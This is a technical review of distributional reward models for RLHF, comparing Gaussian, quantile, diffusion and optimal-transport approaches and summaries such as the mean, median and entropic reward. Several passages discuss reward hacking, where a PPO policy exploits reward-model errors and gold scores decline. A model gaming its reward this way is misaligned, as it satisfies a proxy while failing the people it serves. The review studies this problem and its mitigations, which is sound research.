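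The same scorer labels every response, so the bands don't reflect disagreement between people. The fitted spread mixes the raters' split votes with the difficulty of predicting the outside scorer's band, so it isn't the standard deviation of a human preference distribution. The data preparation also discards comparisons with tied votes, which are among the most disputed.

### The anchor-guided results

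Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets with split votes. Three contain human votes, and the votes in the fourth, PersonalLLM, come from ten existing reward models. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref, the two-anchor versions chose the better response in 78.4% to 82.1% of the pairs in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The plain Gaussian model got 73.2%, and Bradley–Terry with soft labels got 71.7%.

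Some of that gain may come from the outside scorers' knowledge. The Skywork model gets 93.1% on RewardBench on its own, so its labels could improve a weaker reward model even if the scale of the Gaussian didn't matter. Training a Bradley–Terry model on the same labels would test this, but none of the baselines does so. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the version with DeepSeek-V4-Flash labels got 58.2% after training on MultiPref, slightly below the 59.3% for soft-label Bradley–Terry. The advantage on RewardBench also depends on the setting. With an 8-billion-parameter model and the HelpSteer2 dataset, the plain Gaussian got 88.2% and the two-anchor versions got between 87.6% and 88.8%.

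The anchors did weaken the correlation between the predicted means and standard deviations. Without them, the correlation was strong, so the standard deviation added little information beyond the mean.

For the PPO experiment, Fang and colleagues used the 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 20,000 prompts, with a KL coefficient of 0.02. A larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, served as the "gold" standard and scored the policy's answers to 500 other prompts during training. These gold scores stayed high and stable with the two-anchor versions. They soon declined with hard-label Bradley–Terry and the plain Gaussian, a decline that Fang and colleagues attribute to reward hacking.

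All three baselines had performed similarly at best-of-N selection, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Soft-label Bradley–Terry, which has a single output, did not show the same quick decline under PPO. So a variance output was neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent that decline.

Fang and colleagues don't specify which summary of the distribution PPO received. They define a quantile reward only for best-of-N selection, so the policy probably trained on the predicted mean. If so, the two-anchor model helped by producing better means or a better scale, and PPO never used the spread directly.

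The hard-label Bradley–Terry and plain Gaussian models may well have declined partly because their larger rewards pushed the policy harder. Hard-label Bradley–Terry produces larger margins than soft-label Bradley–Terry, and the scale of a plain Gaussian is arbitrary. All the runs used the same KL coefficient, and the description includes no rescaling of the rewards. Running each reward model at several KL coefficients would help separate the effect of reward scale from that of ranking quality.

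### Quantiles, ensembles and AI judges

With numerical ratings, a reward model can learn a distribution without going through comparisons. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, trains a set of linear layers on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each layer predicts one quantile of the ratings for one attribute, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. For a rating s, a predicted value v and a quantile level τ, the loss is

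τ(s − v) if s ≥ v, and (1 − τ)(v − s) if s < v

At τ = 0.1, the loss per point is nine times as large for predicting too high as for predicting too low. For response B, a prediction of −3 has an average loss of 0.875 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.35, and a prediction of 1 has an average loss of 0.125 × 0.9 × 4 = 0.45, so the layer learns −3. At τ = 0.2, the corresponding losses are 0.7 and 0.4, so the layer learns 1. The model can therefore represent B's two groups without assuming a shape for the distribution, though it doesn't describe the distribution below its lowest quantile. Separately trained layers can also cross, with the predicted 20% quantile falling below the predicted 10% quantile.

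A second network, the gate, takes the prompt as input and outputs a weight for each attribute. Each quantile of the combined distribution is the weighted average of the attributes' quantiles at the same level. Dorka trains the gate on comparisons, using the combined distribution's mean as the score in a Bradley–Terry loss. He calls the combined distribution a mixture, but a mixture would average the attributes' probabilities rather than their quantiles. Suppose everyone gives a response 1 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and the gate weights the two equally. Averaging the quantiles puts all the probability at 0, whereas a mixture would put half at each score. The conflict between attributes therefore doesn't widen the combined distribution.

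Dorka aims to model spread that more data can't remove. But if a dataset has only one rating per response, the quantile layers have to learn from how ratings vary among responses that the frozen model represents similarly. That variation includes differences in quality that the model doesn't detect and disagreement between people.

A developer can build an ensemble without a new loss by training several reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Their scores for a response form the reward distribution. Training and scoring both take several times as much compute as for one model, unless the members share most of their parameters. The spread represents model uncertainty rather than disagreement among people. Bradley–Terry scores can differ by an arbitrary constant from one member to the next, so the developer has to remove these offsets before taking a minimum or a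 standard deviation. Otherwise, some of the spread will reflect the offsets.

If each member learned from a different person's comparisons, as in Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, the spread would include disagreement between people. But the developer would need to know who made each comparison and have enough data from each person. PersonalLLM's ten voters are separately developed reward models, so their split votes show how those models differ, which may not match how people differ.

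Using an AI judge's score-token probabilities requires no extra training, only access to the probabilities and one pass through the judge for each response. They have the same form as a categorical reward model's output, so they can be summarized in the same ways. But the judge hasn't been trained to match its probabilities to a population's ratings, and their poor match with human ratings in earlier tests is a good reason to calibrate them before using any summary other than the mean in PPO.

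### Sampling scores from a diffusion head

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into samples that resemble its training data. Most generate images, but *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses one to generate scores. FsfairX, a frozen reward model with about 7.5 billion parameters, converts the prompt and response into a vector. The diffusion head, a transformer with about 12 million parameters, then uses that vector to generate possible scores for the response.

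In training, the head starts from a known score vector r₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

r_t = √ᾱ_t r₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

ᾱ_t falls from near 1 to near 0 as the step t rises, so later steps contain more noise. The head takes the noisy scores, the step and the vector for the text as input, and learns to predict the noise by minimising the squared error. To score a new response, the head starts from pure noise and removes the noise in ten steps. Different starting noise can produce different scores. If the training data contained enough ratings like those for response B, about seven samples in eight should end up near 1 and the rest near −3.

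Wang and colleagues trained two versions. One learned from 569,000 examples with ratings on some of 19 attributes, and it outputs a score for all 19. The other learned from 273,000 comparisons. Comparisons have no scores to add noise to, so this version uses made-up targets, centred on zero, that put the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one. It also uses a Bradley–Terry loss to encourage the right order. The spread of its predicted scores is hard to interpret, because the made-up targets can produce two peaks for a response that resembles both chosen and rejected ones, however strong people's preferences were.

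By default, the model draws 32 samples per response. In principle, any summary of the distribution can be computed from these samples, but estimates of the tails are imprecise. Even with a perfect sampler, all 32 samples would miss response B's objectors about 1.4% of the time, and their average would have a standard error of 0.23. Extra samples add little time because the head processes them in parallel. Scoring a response takes 63.6 milliseconds with 32 samples and 62.4 with one, compared with 39.0 for FsfairX's ordinary single score and 48.1 for Dorka's quantile model. Training both heads took about 1.5 GPU-hours, excluding the time FsfairX needed to process the text.

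The default settings also change the distribution that the samples come from. The head makes one noise prediction with the text and one without it, and the sampler multiplies the difference by 7. A factor of 1 would sample from the distribution the head learned, but with the 19-attribute version it lowers accuracy on the RewardBench v2 benchmark from 65.6 to 57.6. Taking 50 denoising steps instead of ten lowers accuracy to 51.3, although more steps should normally follow the learned process more closely. The settings that rank responses best may therefore distort the spread of the samples, though the default samples matched repeated human ratings of helpfulness better than three simple baselines did.

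Wang and colleagues report an average of 66.2 across six benchmark scores for the 19-attribute version. Much of its lead over similar models comes from one benchmark, RMB, as separating it from the other five scores shows:

| Reward model | RMB | Average of the other five | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, 19 attributes | 78.0 | 63.9 | 66.2 |
| Diffusion, comparisons | 78.2 | 63.3 | 65.8 |
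| Quantiles (Dorka's 8B model) | 61.1 | 64.7 | 64.1 |
| FsfairX, single score | 70.2 | 63.1 | 64.3 |
| ArmoRM, single score | 64.6 | 61.9 | 62.3 |

Without RMB, the quantile model is slightly ahead. Wang and colleagues describe their comparison with ArmoRM and the quantile model as matched in data and backbone, but the quantile model's name indicates Llama 3.1, while the diffusion model builds on Llama 3. They also chose the head's settings using RewardBench v2, which is one of the six scores. Rerunning the sampler with ten random seeds gave an average of 65.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so sampling noise doesn't explain the lead over ArmoRM. Those reruns used the same trained head, so they don't measure how much retraining the head would change the result. A newer single-score model of similar size, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, averages 76.9. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their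 training set is far smaller than those of industrial reward models.

Their RLHF experiment used PPO to train the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on 62,880 prompts from UltraFeedback. Separate runs used rewards from ArmoRM, FsfairX and the 19-attribute diffusion model, with the same starting policy and training setup. GPT-4.1 judged the resulting policies on two chatbot benchmarks. On MT-Bench, the starting policy scored 59.4, and the trained policies scored 71.5 with ArmoRM, 73.6 with FsfairX and 74.8 with the diffusion model. On the harder Arena-Hard v2, the starting policy and the ArmoRM policy both scored 1.0, the FsfairX policy 1.3 and the diffusion policy 2.0. Each policy has only one score per benchmark, with no measure of variation between training runs, so the small gaps between the diffusion model and FsfairX may not be reliable.

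For the diffusion runs, Wang and colleagues averaged the 32 samples and then the 19 attributes to get the PPO reward, which included no penalty for disagreement. They tried subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation only when choosing among finished answers, where it helped slightly. Even if the head learned the distributions of responses A and B perfectly, the average of its samples would still be 0.5 for each, apart from sampling noise.

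## Using the mean as the reward

The simplest way to turn a learned distribution into a PPO reward is to take its mean. Li and colleagues built an early system that does this, the Distributional Preference Reward Model. Their 2024 workshop paper uses language models that are small and old by now, but it covers every step from votes to reward.

### From votes to a reward

Each rater puts a response in one of six categories, which combine three levels of helpfulness with a verdict of harmless or harmful. A table gives each category a score:

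| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1 | −1 |
| Moderately helpful | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Not helpful | −1 | −3 |

Collecting many human votes on each response would have cost too much, so Li and colleagues simulated them with a commercial language model. They took 8,000 training examples from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference dataset and 4,000 from the harmlessness part. For each response, the language model first estimated how a diverse population would divide across the six categories. For the rejected response in each pair, the prompt included the estimate for the chosen response and an instruction to expect something worse.

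The model then played seven personas, including a strict scientist, a kindergarten teacher, an aggressive politician and an impulsive teenager. Each persona voted for one category, and a Bayesian update combined these votes with the initial estimate. In the textbook version of this update, the initial estimate counts as a fixed number of earlier votes. Suppose the estimate puts 80% of people in the top category and counts as ten votes. If five of the seven personas choose that category, its new share is (8 + 5)/(10 + 7), or 76%. A developer can add later votes in the same way if opinions change.

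If all the votes are in one category, Li and colleagues move a small share, such as 0.1%, to a neighbouring one to keep the reward model from becoming overconfident. Ordinary label smoothing would spread that share over all categories, including the harmful ones. For a response with unanimous top marks, moving 1% of the votes to the nearest category lowers the mean by 0.005, while spreading 1% evenly over the other five lowers it by 0.022.

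The reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs six shares. Its training loss comes from optimal transport, a theory about the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another:

L = min_T Σᵢ Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ|

Here Tᵢⱼ is the share of people moved from category i in the prediction to category j in the target, and rᵢ and rⱼ are the scores of those categories. Together, the moves must turn the prediction into the target.

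Suppose 90% of people find a response helpful and harmless, and the other 10% find it moderately helpful and harmless. Two reward models predict the 90% correctly but are wrong about the rest. One predicts that they find the response unhelpful and harmless, and the other predicts that they find it unhelpful and harmful. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting categories, depends only on the probabilities a model assigns to the categories people chose, so it is the same for both models. The transport loss is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 for the harmless prediction and 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35 for the harmful one.

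The transport loss suits the mean particularly well because moving people between categories can't change the mean by more than the share of people moved times the distance they move. A prediction with a transport loss of 0.05 therefore has a mean within 0.05 of the target's.

For PPO, Li and colleagues reduce the predicted shares μᵢ to a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = Σᵢ μᵢ rᵢ

If the model predicts that 70% of people will put a response in the top category, 20% will find it moderately helpful and harmless, and 10% will find it unhelpful and harmless, the reward is 0.7 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7. Since PPO receives only this sum, an equally accurate model that predicted the mean directly would work just as well. But predicting all six shares might make the mean more accurate, and it lets the developer try another way of summarizing them later.

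### The score table as a value judgement

The score table determines how many satisfied readers offset one who objects. Compared with A's unanimous 0.5, each reader who gives response B a 1 adds 0.5 points and each who gives it a −3 subtracts 3.5, so it takes seven satisfied readers to offset one who objects. B has exactly that ratio, so its mean equals A's.

If the worst category scored −2 instead of −3, B's mean would be 0.625 and B would rank above A. At −4, B's mean would be 0.375 and A would rank higher. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, a gap of 0.125 in either direction multiplies the odds of the favoured response by about 3.5. Neither category votes nor comparisons can show which score is right for the worst category.

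Some of the choices in the table are less obvious. A harmful response scores 2 points lower than a harmless one at every level of helpfulness, and an unhelpful response also scores 2 points lower than a helpful one. As a result, "not helpful, harmless" and "helpful, harmful" both score −1, including in the latest version of Li and colleagues' paper. Suppose everyone considers a refusal useless but safe, and a set of dangerous instructions useful but harmful. Both responses get a reward of −1, so the reward used in PPO does not favor the refusal.

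The transport loss doesn't distinguish between these two categories either, because moving people from one to the other adds nothing to the loss. If everyone finds a response unhelpful but harmless, a reward model could predict that everyone finds it helpful but harmful and still have a loss of zero. The mean would be correct, so this causes no problem as long as the developer keeps the same table of scores. But if the developer later decided that harm should lower the score by 3 points, changing the table wouldn't be enough, because training never penalised the model for confusing the two categories. Using cross-entropy, or adding a small penalty for moving people between harmless and harmful, would avoid this.

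The category definitions also overlap. An unhelpful response may be one that "provides incorrect or irrelevant information", and a harmful response is one that gives incorrect or misleading information which could confuse people. A rater could reasonably put a response with a minor factual mistake in both categories, which gives it the lowest score on the scale.

Even with an agreed table, the mean is sensitive to small errors in the predicted share of people who object. If the reward model predicts that 10% of people object to response B instead of 12.5%, B's mean rises to 0.6, above A's.

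### What the experiments found

Li and colleagues based their reward models on OPT-1.3B and used them to train OPT and Llama policies with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters. For each policy they compared five versions: the starting model, one trained by PPO with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward, and three trained by PPO with the mean of a predicted distribution as the reward. For those three, they trained the reward model with cross-entropy, a Wasserstein distance or the optimal-transport loss.

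In one test, the distributional reward model itself estimated how people would judge the new policies' responses. For the 2.7-billion-parameter policy, the transport version raised the share in the top category from the starting model's 23.5% to 30.0% and lowered the share in the worst category from 3.9% to 1.7%. The Bradley–Terry version barely changed either share. Applying the score table to all six shares gives means of 0.26 for the starting model, 0.24 for Bradley–Terry and 0.41 for the transport version. But PPO had trained the policy to score well on this kind of reward model, so these numbers would probably have improved even if the policy had only learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

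In another test, the commercial language model again played different personas and picked the best of the five responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. It chose the transport version most often. Because the same model had supplied the training votes, this mostly confirms that the policy learned that model's preferences.

In the most useful test, people chose the best of five responses to prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that Li and colleagues had not used for PPO. The policies in this test were based on Llama 2 7B.

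| Version | Share of human choices |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.6% |
| PPO with Bradley–Terry reward | 17.0% |
| PPO with mean, cross-entropy loss | 17.8% |
| PPO with mean, Wasserstein loss | 21.9% |
| PPO with mean, optimal-transport loss | 29.7% |

If people had chosen at random, each version would have got 20%. The transport version leads Bradley–Terry by 12.7 percentage points, but Li and colleagues don't state how many people took part. The standard error of that lead would be nearly 7 points with 100 independent choices and about 2 with 1,000.

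The results are little help in judging whether the mean is a good summary, because all three distributional versions used it. They ranged from 17.8% to 29.7%, so something else must explain most of the difference. With cross-entropy, the mean did barely better than Bradley–Terry. The gap between the last two rows is puzzling, because a transport loss whose costs are differences in score is itself a Wasserstein distance. Some of the gap may be due to variation between training runs.

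Li and colleagues didn't try the median, the minimum or any other summary of the same predicted distributions. Their comparison with Bradley–Terry also changes several things at once, because the distributional models use a different output and loss and learned from the commercial model's category votes. A reward model that predicts the mean score directly from the same votes would be a useful control. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated votes are biased and recommend collecting real ones.

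### Two claims about the mean

Li and colleagues also defend the mean with a theorem. It states that one response has a higher reward than another exactly when its distribution is closer, in transport distance, to an ideal in which everyone gives the response the highest score.

This is true, but it is only another way of writing the mean. To reach unanimous top marks, every vote has to move up to 1, and a vote with score rᵢ has to move by 1 − rᵢ. The total cost is

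Σᵢ μᵢ (1 − rᵢ) = 1 − Σᵢ μᵢ rᵢ

which is the top score minus the mean. Responses A and B are both at a distance of 0.5 from the ideal.

The theorem also depends on the measure of distance. If we square the difference in scores when moving a vote, as in the 2-Wasserstein distance, the total movement needed to reach the ideal is 0.25 for A and 0.125 × 16 = 2 for B, so A is much closer. The paper's proof doesn't cover such distances, though it appears to, because it only raises the total to a power, which can't change the order of two responses. Since the measure of distance determines which summary is best, the theorem gives no independent reason to choose the mean.

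Li and colleagues also claim that a response gets a higher reward if more people think it is better. This is false if, for example, three raters give one response scores of 1, 1 and −3 and give another 0.5 each. Two of the three prefer the first response, but its mean is −0.33, against 0.5 for the second. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy would multiply the odds in favour of the less popular response by about 4,160. The proof fails because it defines the more widely accepted response as the one closer to the ideal, which assumes the conclusion.

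The response with the higher mean may still be the better one here. One person in three found the popular response unhelpful and harmful, and a developer might well want the policy to avoid it. But a developer who wants the policy to follow the majority needs a different rule. Even Borda count would rank the response preferred by the two raters first.

A weaker version of the claim does hold. Suppose that for every score on the scale, at least as many people give the first response that score or higher as give it to the second. Then the first response's mean is at least as high, whatever numbers the table contains, as long as the categories stay in the same order. The mean therefore satisfies unanimity, so if everyone scores one response higher than another, its mean is higher too. Changing the table can reverse the order of A and B because they don't meet the condition, since more people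 give B a 1 but more people give A at least 0.5.

### One random rater per response

A developer can train on the mean without estimating a distribution. Each time the policy writes a response, the developer picks one person at random from the population and uses that person's score as the reward.

To see why this works, start with the plain policy gradient, the simpler update on which PPO builds. If the rater's score is S, the response's contribution to the update is

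g = (S − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

where ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes the response more likely, and b is a baseline such as the value network's prediction. The choice of rater affects S but neither of the other two terms. Averaging over raters therefore gives

E[g | x, y] = (r̄(x, y) − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

where r̄(x, y) is the mean of the preference distribution. Using the mean as the reward gives exactly this update. The KL penalty doesn't depend on the rater, so it adds the same amount in both cases.

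Using one rater makes the reward noisy. With a baseline of 0.5, response A always gives S − b = 0. Response B gives 0.5 seven times in eight and −3.5 once in eight, which also averages to zero, but each update still makes B more or less likely. The extra variance in the gradient is the variance of the raters' scores, 1.75 for B, multiplied by the squared length of ∇ log π(y | x). Averaging the scores of k random raters divides this extra variance by k. A developer would need 175 raters to reduce the standard error of B's reward to 0.1.

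The raters also have to represent the population. If 25% of the panel objects to B instead of 12.5%, the expected reward is 0, because that is the panel's mean.

When each response gets one random score, the expected update can reflect only the average of the scores or of some transformation of them. No transformation makes that average equal the median or the minimum for every distribution. A developer who uses a single rating per response directly as the reward is therefore training on the mean, perhaps without having thought about it.

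Many systems with AI judges do something similar. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a judge generates "True" or "False" for whether a response meets a criterion, and the response earns a fixed reward w if the sampled answer is "True". If the probability of "True" is 0.6, the reward is w 60% of the time and 0 the rest of the time. The developer could instead use the expected reward, which is w times the probability of "True", or 0.6w in this case.

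*Auditing the Judge* (2026) calls the binary verdict a "one-bit degradation" of the judge's probability. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the loss by taking the judge's next-token probabilities for "Yes" and "No" and computing

σ(log P(Yes) − log P(No)) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

This gives the expected value of the verdict without sampling noise, provided the judge always answers with one of those two words. It needs the judge's token probabilities, which some commercial services provide for only the 20 most likely tokens.

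*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* offers a parallel in training the reward model itself. It studies labels such as "slightly better" as a finer alternative to a binary choice. If the finer labels are right on average, they have the provable advantage of reducing Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise.

PPO's clipping makes the random-rater equivalence approximate. At the first update on a new batch, the ratio ρ is 1 for every token, so clipping has no effect and the expected gradients match. On later passes, the limit on each token's probability does not depend on the size of the advantage.

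Suppose the updates push one of response B's tokens to the clipping limit, with ε = 0.2. A score of 1 raises the token's probability by 20%. A score of −3 lowers it by 20%, even though the resulting advantage is seven times as large. On average, the probability rises by 0.875 × 20% − 0.125 × 20% = 15%. If PPO used the mean score instead, the advantage would be zero and the probability wouldn't change. In this extreme case, clipping makes the scores count more like votes, which favors the majority. The distortion is smaller when fewer tokens reach the limit, for example because the developer makes fewer passes over each batch.

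### Mode and median

The mode is the most common score, and the median is the middle one when the scores are in order. Response A has a mode and median of 0.5, and response B has a mode and median of 1, so B is half a point ahead on both measures.

Objectors don't affect the mode or median until they make up half the population. If 49% of people gave B a −3, its mode and median would still be 1, but its mean would fall to −0.96. At 51%, the mode and median would drop to −3. Near that point, an error of 2 percentage points in the predicted shares can change a reward based on the mode or median by 4 points, but it changes the mean by only 0.08.

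With more than two possible scores, the mode can be a score that only a minority of people gave. If 35% of people give a response a 1, 33% give it a −1 and 32% give it a −3, the mode is 1, while the median is −1 and the mean is −0.94.

One advantage of the median over the mean is that it depends only on the order of the categories. If the developer changed the worst score from −3 to −300, B's median would stay at 1. Raters who dislike a response also can't lower its median further by exaggerating how bad it is. A developer who doesn't trust the numbers in the score table might therefore prefer the median, but would have to accept a reward that can fail to reflect the preferences of almost half the population.

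The mean is easier to correct than the median when a panel isn't representative. If doctors give a response a mean of 0.8 and patients give it a mean of 0.2, a population with one doctor for every three patients has a mean of 0.35. The developer can't calculate the combined population's median from the two groups' medians and would need each group's full distribution.

*TrustJudge* (2025) recommends the mean over the mode because the mode gives the same score to different distributions. The mean also does this, as responses A and B show, but less often, because most small changes in the distribution change the mean without changing the mode.

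### Evidence from AI judges

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compares these summaries on AI judges. Wang and colleagues took the probabilities that the judges assigned to possible scores or verdicts, summarised them in several ways and checked how often each summary picked the better of two responses. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases, which covered four judges, three ways of asking for a judgement, prompts with and without written reasoning, and five sets of comparisons. Many of the cases share judges and data, so they amount to far fewer than 120 independent tests.

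The table shows the accuracy of two judges that scored one response at a time from 1 to 9, without writing out their reasoning. A tie counts as half right.

| Judge and benchmark | Mode | Median | Rounded mean | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 84.0% | 84.6% | 85.2% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 80.5% | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 72.2% | 73.6% | 75.0% | 79.3% |
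| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 71.9% | 73.9% | 75.0% | 81.5% |

Rounding the mean to a whole number removes much of its advantage over the mode, which suggests that the mean does better mainly because it avoids ties. The tie rates for GPT-4o on RewardBench support this. The mode tied on 17% of the pairs, and the mean was correct on 72% of those. Getting 72% instead of 50% on 17% of the pairs adds about 3.7 points of accuracy, close to the actual difference of 4.0.

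A finer scale has a similar effect. With scores from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's rounded mean reached 86.5% on RewardBench, almost the same as the unrounded mean's 86.7%. The median rose slightly to 85.2%, but the mode fell to 81.7%.

*Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) uses the mean for the same reason. Suppose a response deserves a 3.8 but the reward model can only write whole numbers from 1 to 5. It has to write 4, but if it assigns probabilities of 20% to 3 and 80% to 4, the mean is 3.8. The spread here only serves to express a decimal. Probabilities of 30% for 1 and 70% for 5 would also give 3.8, but they might reflect a serious conflict.

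Ties matter for PPO because equal rewards provide no signal for favoring one response over another. The mean preserves slight preferences that the mode discards, but a small KL coefficient amplifies those preferences along with any errors in them. Wang and colleagues tested only how well the summaries pick the better response, and didn't use any of them for reinforcement learning.

Their accuracy results also provide little evidence about combining the views of people who disagree, because on MT-Bench they measured accuracy only on the 1,132 of 1,814 comparisons where the human verdicts were unanimous. They did use the disputed comparisons to measure squared error, and the mean again did best, with an error of 0.097 for GPT-4o, against 0.142 for the median and 0.145 for the mode. But the target was the average of the human votes, and a summary that can take intermediate values has an obvious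 advantage in matching an average. The result can't show that a developer should aim for the average.

The judge's prompt affects how much the mean can help. When Wang and colleagues stopped asking judges to write out their reasoning before scoring single responses, accuracy on RewardBench rose by an average of 6.5 points with the mean and 1.4 with the mode. They attribute this to written reasoning narrowing the judges' distributions. Across single and paired scoring, the mean did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases.

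This doesn't hold for every format. When the small judge Prometheus-2-7B chose the better of two responses, removing the reasoning lowered the mean's accuracy on MT-Bench from 75.4% to 33.4%.

The mean also makes it easier to deal with position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the responses, and combine the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B chose between two responses or declared a tie, taking the mode of each answer's distribution and then combining the two modes gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench. Averaging the two distributions before taking the mode gave 73.1%. With the mean, accuracy was 73.2% either way.

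Wang and colleagues also tried subtracting a measure of downside spread from each score distribution before comparing means. This was slightly more accurate than using the plain mean in three of the four rows of the table above. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, for example, accuracy rose from 88.0% to 88.4%.

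## Lowering the reward for spread

If PPO uses the mean, responses A and B get the same reward even though one reader in eight finds B unhelpful and harmful. A developer who wants the policy to produce A more often than B can subtract a penalty from the reward of any response whose scores are spread out. Most rules for doing this come from work on reward model errors rather than on disagreement between people.

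Researchers call lowering the reward where the reward model is uncertain "pessimism". *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) illustrates the problem that pessimism addresses with two responses. The reward model scores one slightly higher but is much less certain about it. An algorithm that maximises the estimated reward as if it were exact will favour that response. With thousands of possible responses, the highest-scoring ones will often be those the reward model happens to overrate.

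### Variance penalties and the minimum

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two pessimistic summaries of the scores from an ensemble of reward models. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

reward = mean − λ × variance

Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score in the ensemble as the reward. It has no coefficient to tune, and it overrates a response only if every member does. However, it ignores all the other scores.

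Both rules work on any set of scores, including scores from people. Response B has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1.75, so a variance penalty with λ = 0.5 gives it a reward of −0.375, and the minimum gives it −3. Response A keeps its reward of 0.5 under both rules because its scores have no spread.

A large λ can produce absurd rankings. Suppose everyone gives response C a −3. Its variance is zero, so its reward is −3. If λ is above 2, B's reward is even lower, and PPO would favour C over B, although nobody scores C higher and 87.5% of people score it four points lower. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation can also rank C above B, but only if the multiple is above about 2.65. Using the minimum score as the reward never ranks a response below one that everybody scores lower.

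### An adversary who can change the distribution

Hahami and colleagues derive both rules, and the mean, from a single formula. They imagine an adversary who can replace the reward distribution p with any other distribution Q, after which the developer receives the mean of Q. If changes were free, the adversary would put all the probability on the lowest possible score. So the adversary has to pay β times the KL divergence of Q from p, and the reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

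min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) }

To solve this, let C = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and define a tilted distribution that gives more weight to low scores:

Q\*(r) = p(r) exp(−r/β) / C

Substituting this definition into KL(Q ‖ Q\*) and rearranging gives

E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) = β KL(Q ‖ Q\*) − β log C

Only the first term on the right depends on Q. It is never negative, and it equals zero when Q = Q\*. The adversary therefore chooses Q\*, and what remains is the entropic reward:

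−β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

For response B with β = 1, the adversary raises the objectors' share from 12.5% to 88.6%, which lowers the mean reward to −2.55. Adding the penalty of 1.50 for this reweighting gives B an entropic reward of about −1.04.

When β is very large, the penalty on even small changes is too high, so the adversary leaves p unchanged and the reward is the mean. When β is close to zero, changes carry almost no penalty and the reward approaches the minimum. If a share q of people give the lowest score, the entropic reward for small β is roughly that score plus β log(1/q). With β = 0.1, B's entropic reward is about −2.79. Reducing the share who give B the lowest score from 12.5% to 1% would raise its mean from 0.5 to 0.96, but its entropic reward would still be −2.54.

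If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², then E_p[exp(−r/β)] = exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the entropic reward is exactly

μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). Response B's distribution has two separate peaks, so it isn't close to Gaussian. At β = 1 the Gaussian formula gives −0.375, which is too lenient. At β = 0.1 it gives −8.25, far below any reader's score. The formula falls below −3 whenever β is less than 0.25.

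We can see how strict these summaries are by varying the share of people who object to B until B's reward drops to A's 0.5.

| Summary | B's reward with 12.5% objecting | Share of objectors at which B ties with A |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| Gaussian formula, β = 1 | −0.375 | 4.3% |
| Entropic reward, β = 1 | −1.04 | 1.2% |
| Gaussian formula, β = 0.1 | −8.25 | 0.6% |
| Entropic reward, β = 0.1 | −2.79 | Less than one in a quadrillion |
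| Minimum | −3 | Any |

At β = 0.1, a single objector anywhere on Earth would put B below A. That is hard to defend as a way of weighing people's opinions, though it might suit a few kinds of severe harm.

For lopsided distributions without heavy tails, Hahami and colleagues suggest adding correction terms to the formula, starting with one for asymmetry. This doesn't work for B at β = 1, because the series for B only converges if β is above about 1.08. The asymmetry term changes the estimate from −0.375 to −1.25, and the next term changes it to −1.65, while the correct value is −1.04. A reward model that outputs probabilities for fixed score levels avoids the problem, because the developer can compute the entropic reward directly from those probabilities.

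For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to PPO's KL coefficient, though they acknowledge that the two need not be equal. Sharing the value saves the developer from tuning λ. But the KL coefficient controls how far the policy can move from the reference policy, and there is no obvious reason it should also measure how wrong the reward distribution might be. Their paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show whether the shared value works in practice.

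### Estimating spread from a few scores

Ensembles usually have between three and ten members, which is too few to estimate a variance well. For Gaussian scores, Hahami and colleagues give the relative error of the estimated variance as √(2/(K − 1)), where K is the number of members. The error is 71% with five members, and reducing it to 10% would take 201 members.

The error is even larger with B's lopsided distribution. If five random people rate B, the relative error of the estimated variance is about 106%. About 51% of the time, none of the five objects, so the estimated variance is zero and every summary gives B a reward of 1. Another 37% of the time, exactly one objects. With β = 0.1, the Gaussian formula then gives −15.8, while averaging exp(−r/β) over the five scores gives an entropic reward of −2.84.

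Hahami and colleagues recommend the Gaussian formula as the default for small ensembles. They point out that the direct estimate of the entropic reward is too high on average, and that a single low score can dominate it when β is small. Despite these drawbacks, the direct estimate stays within the range of the observed scores, whereas the Gaussian formula gives a reward outside that range for B when β is small.

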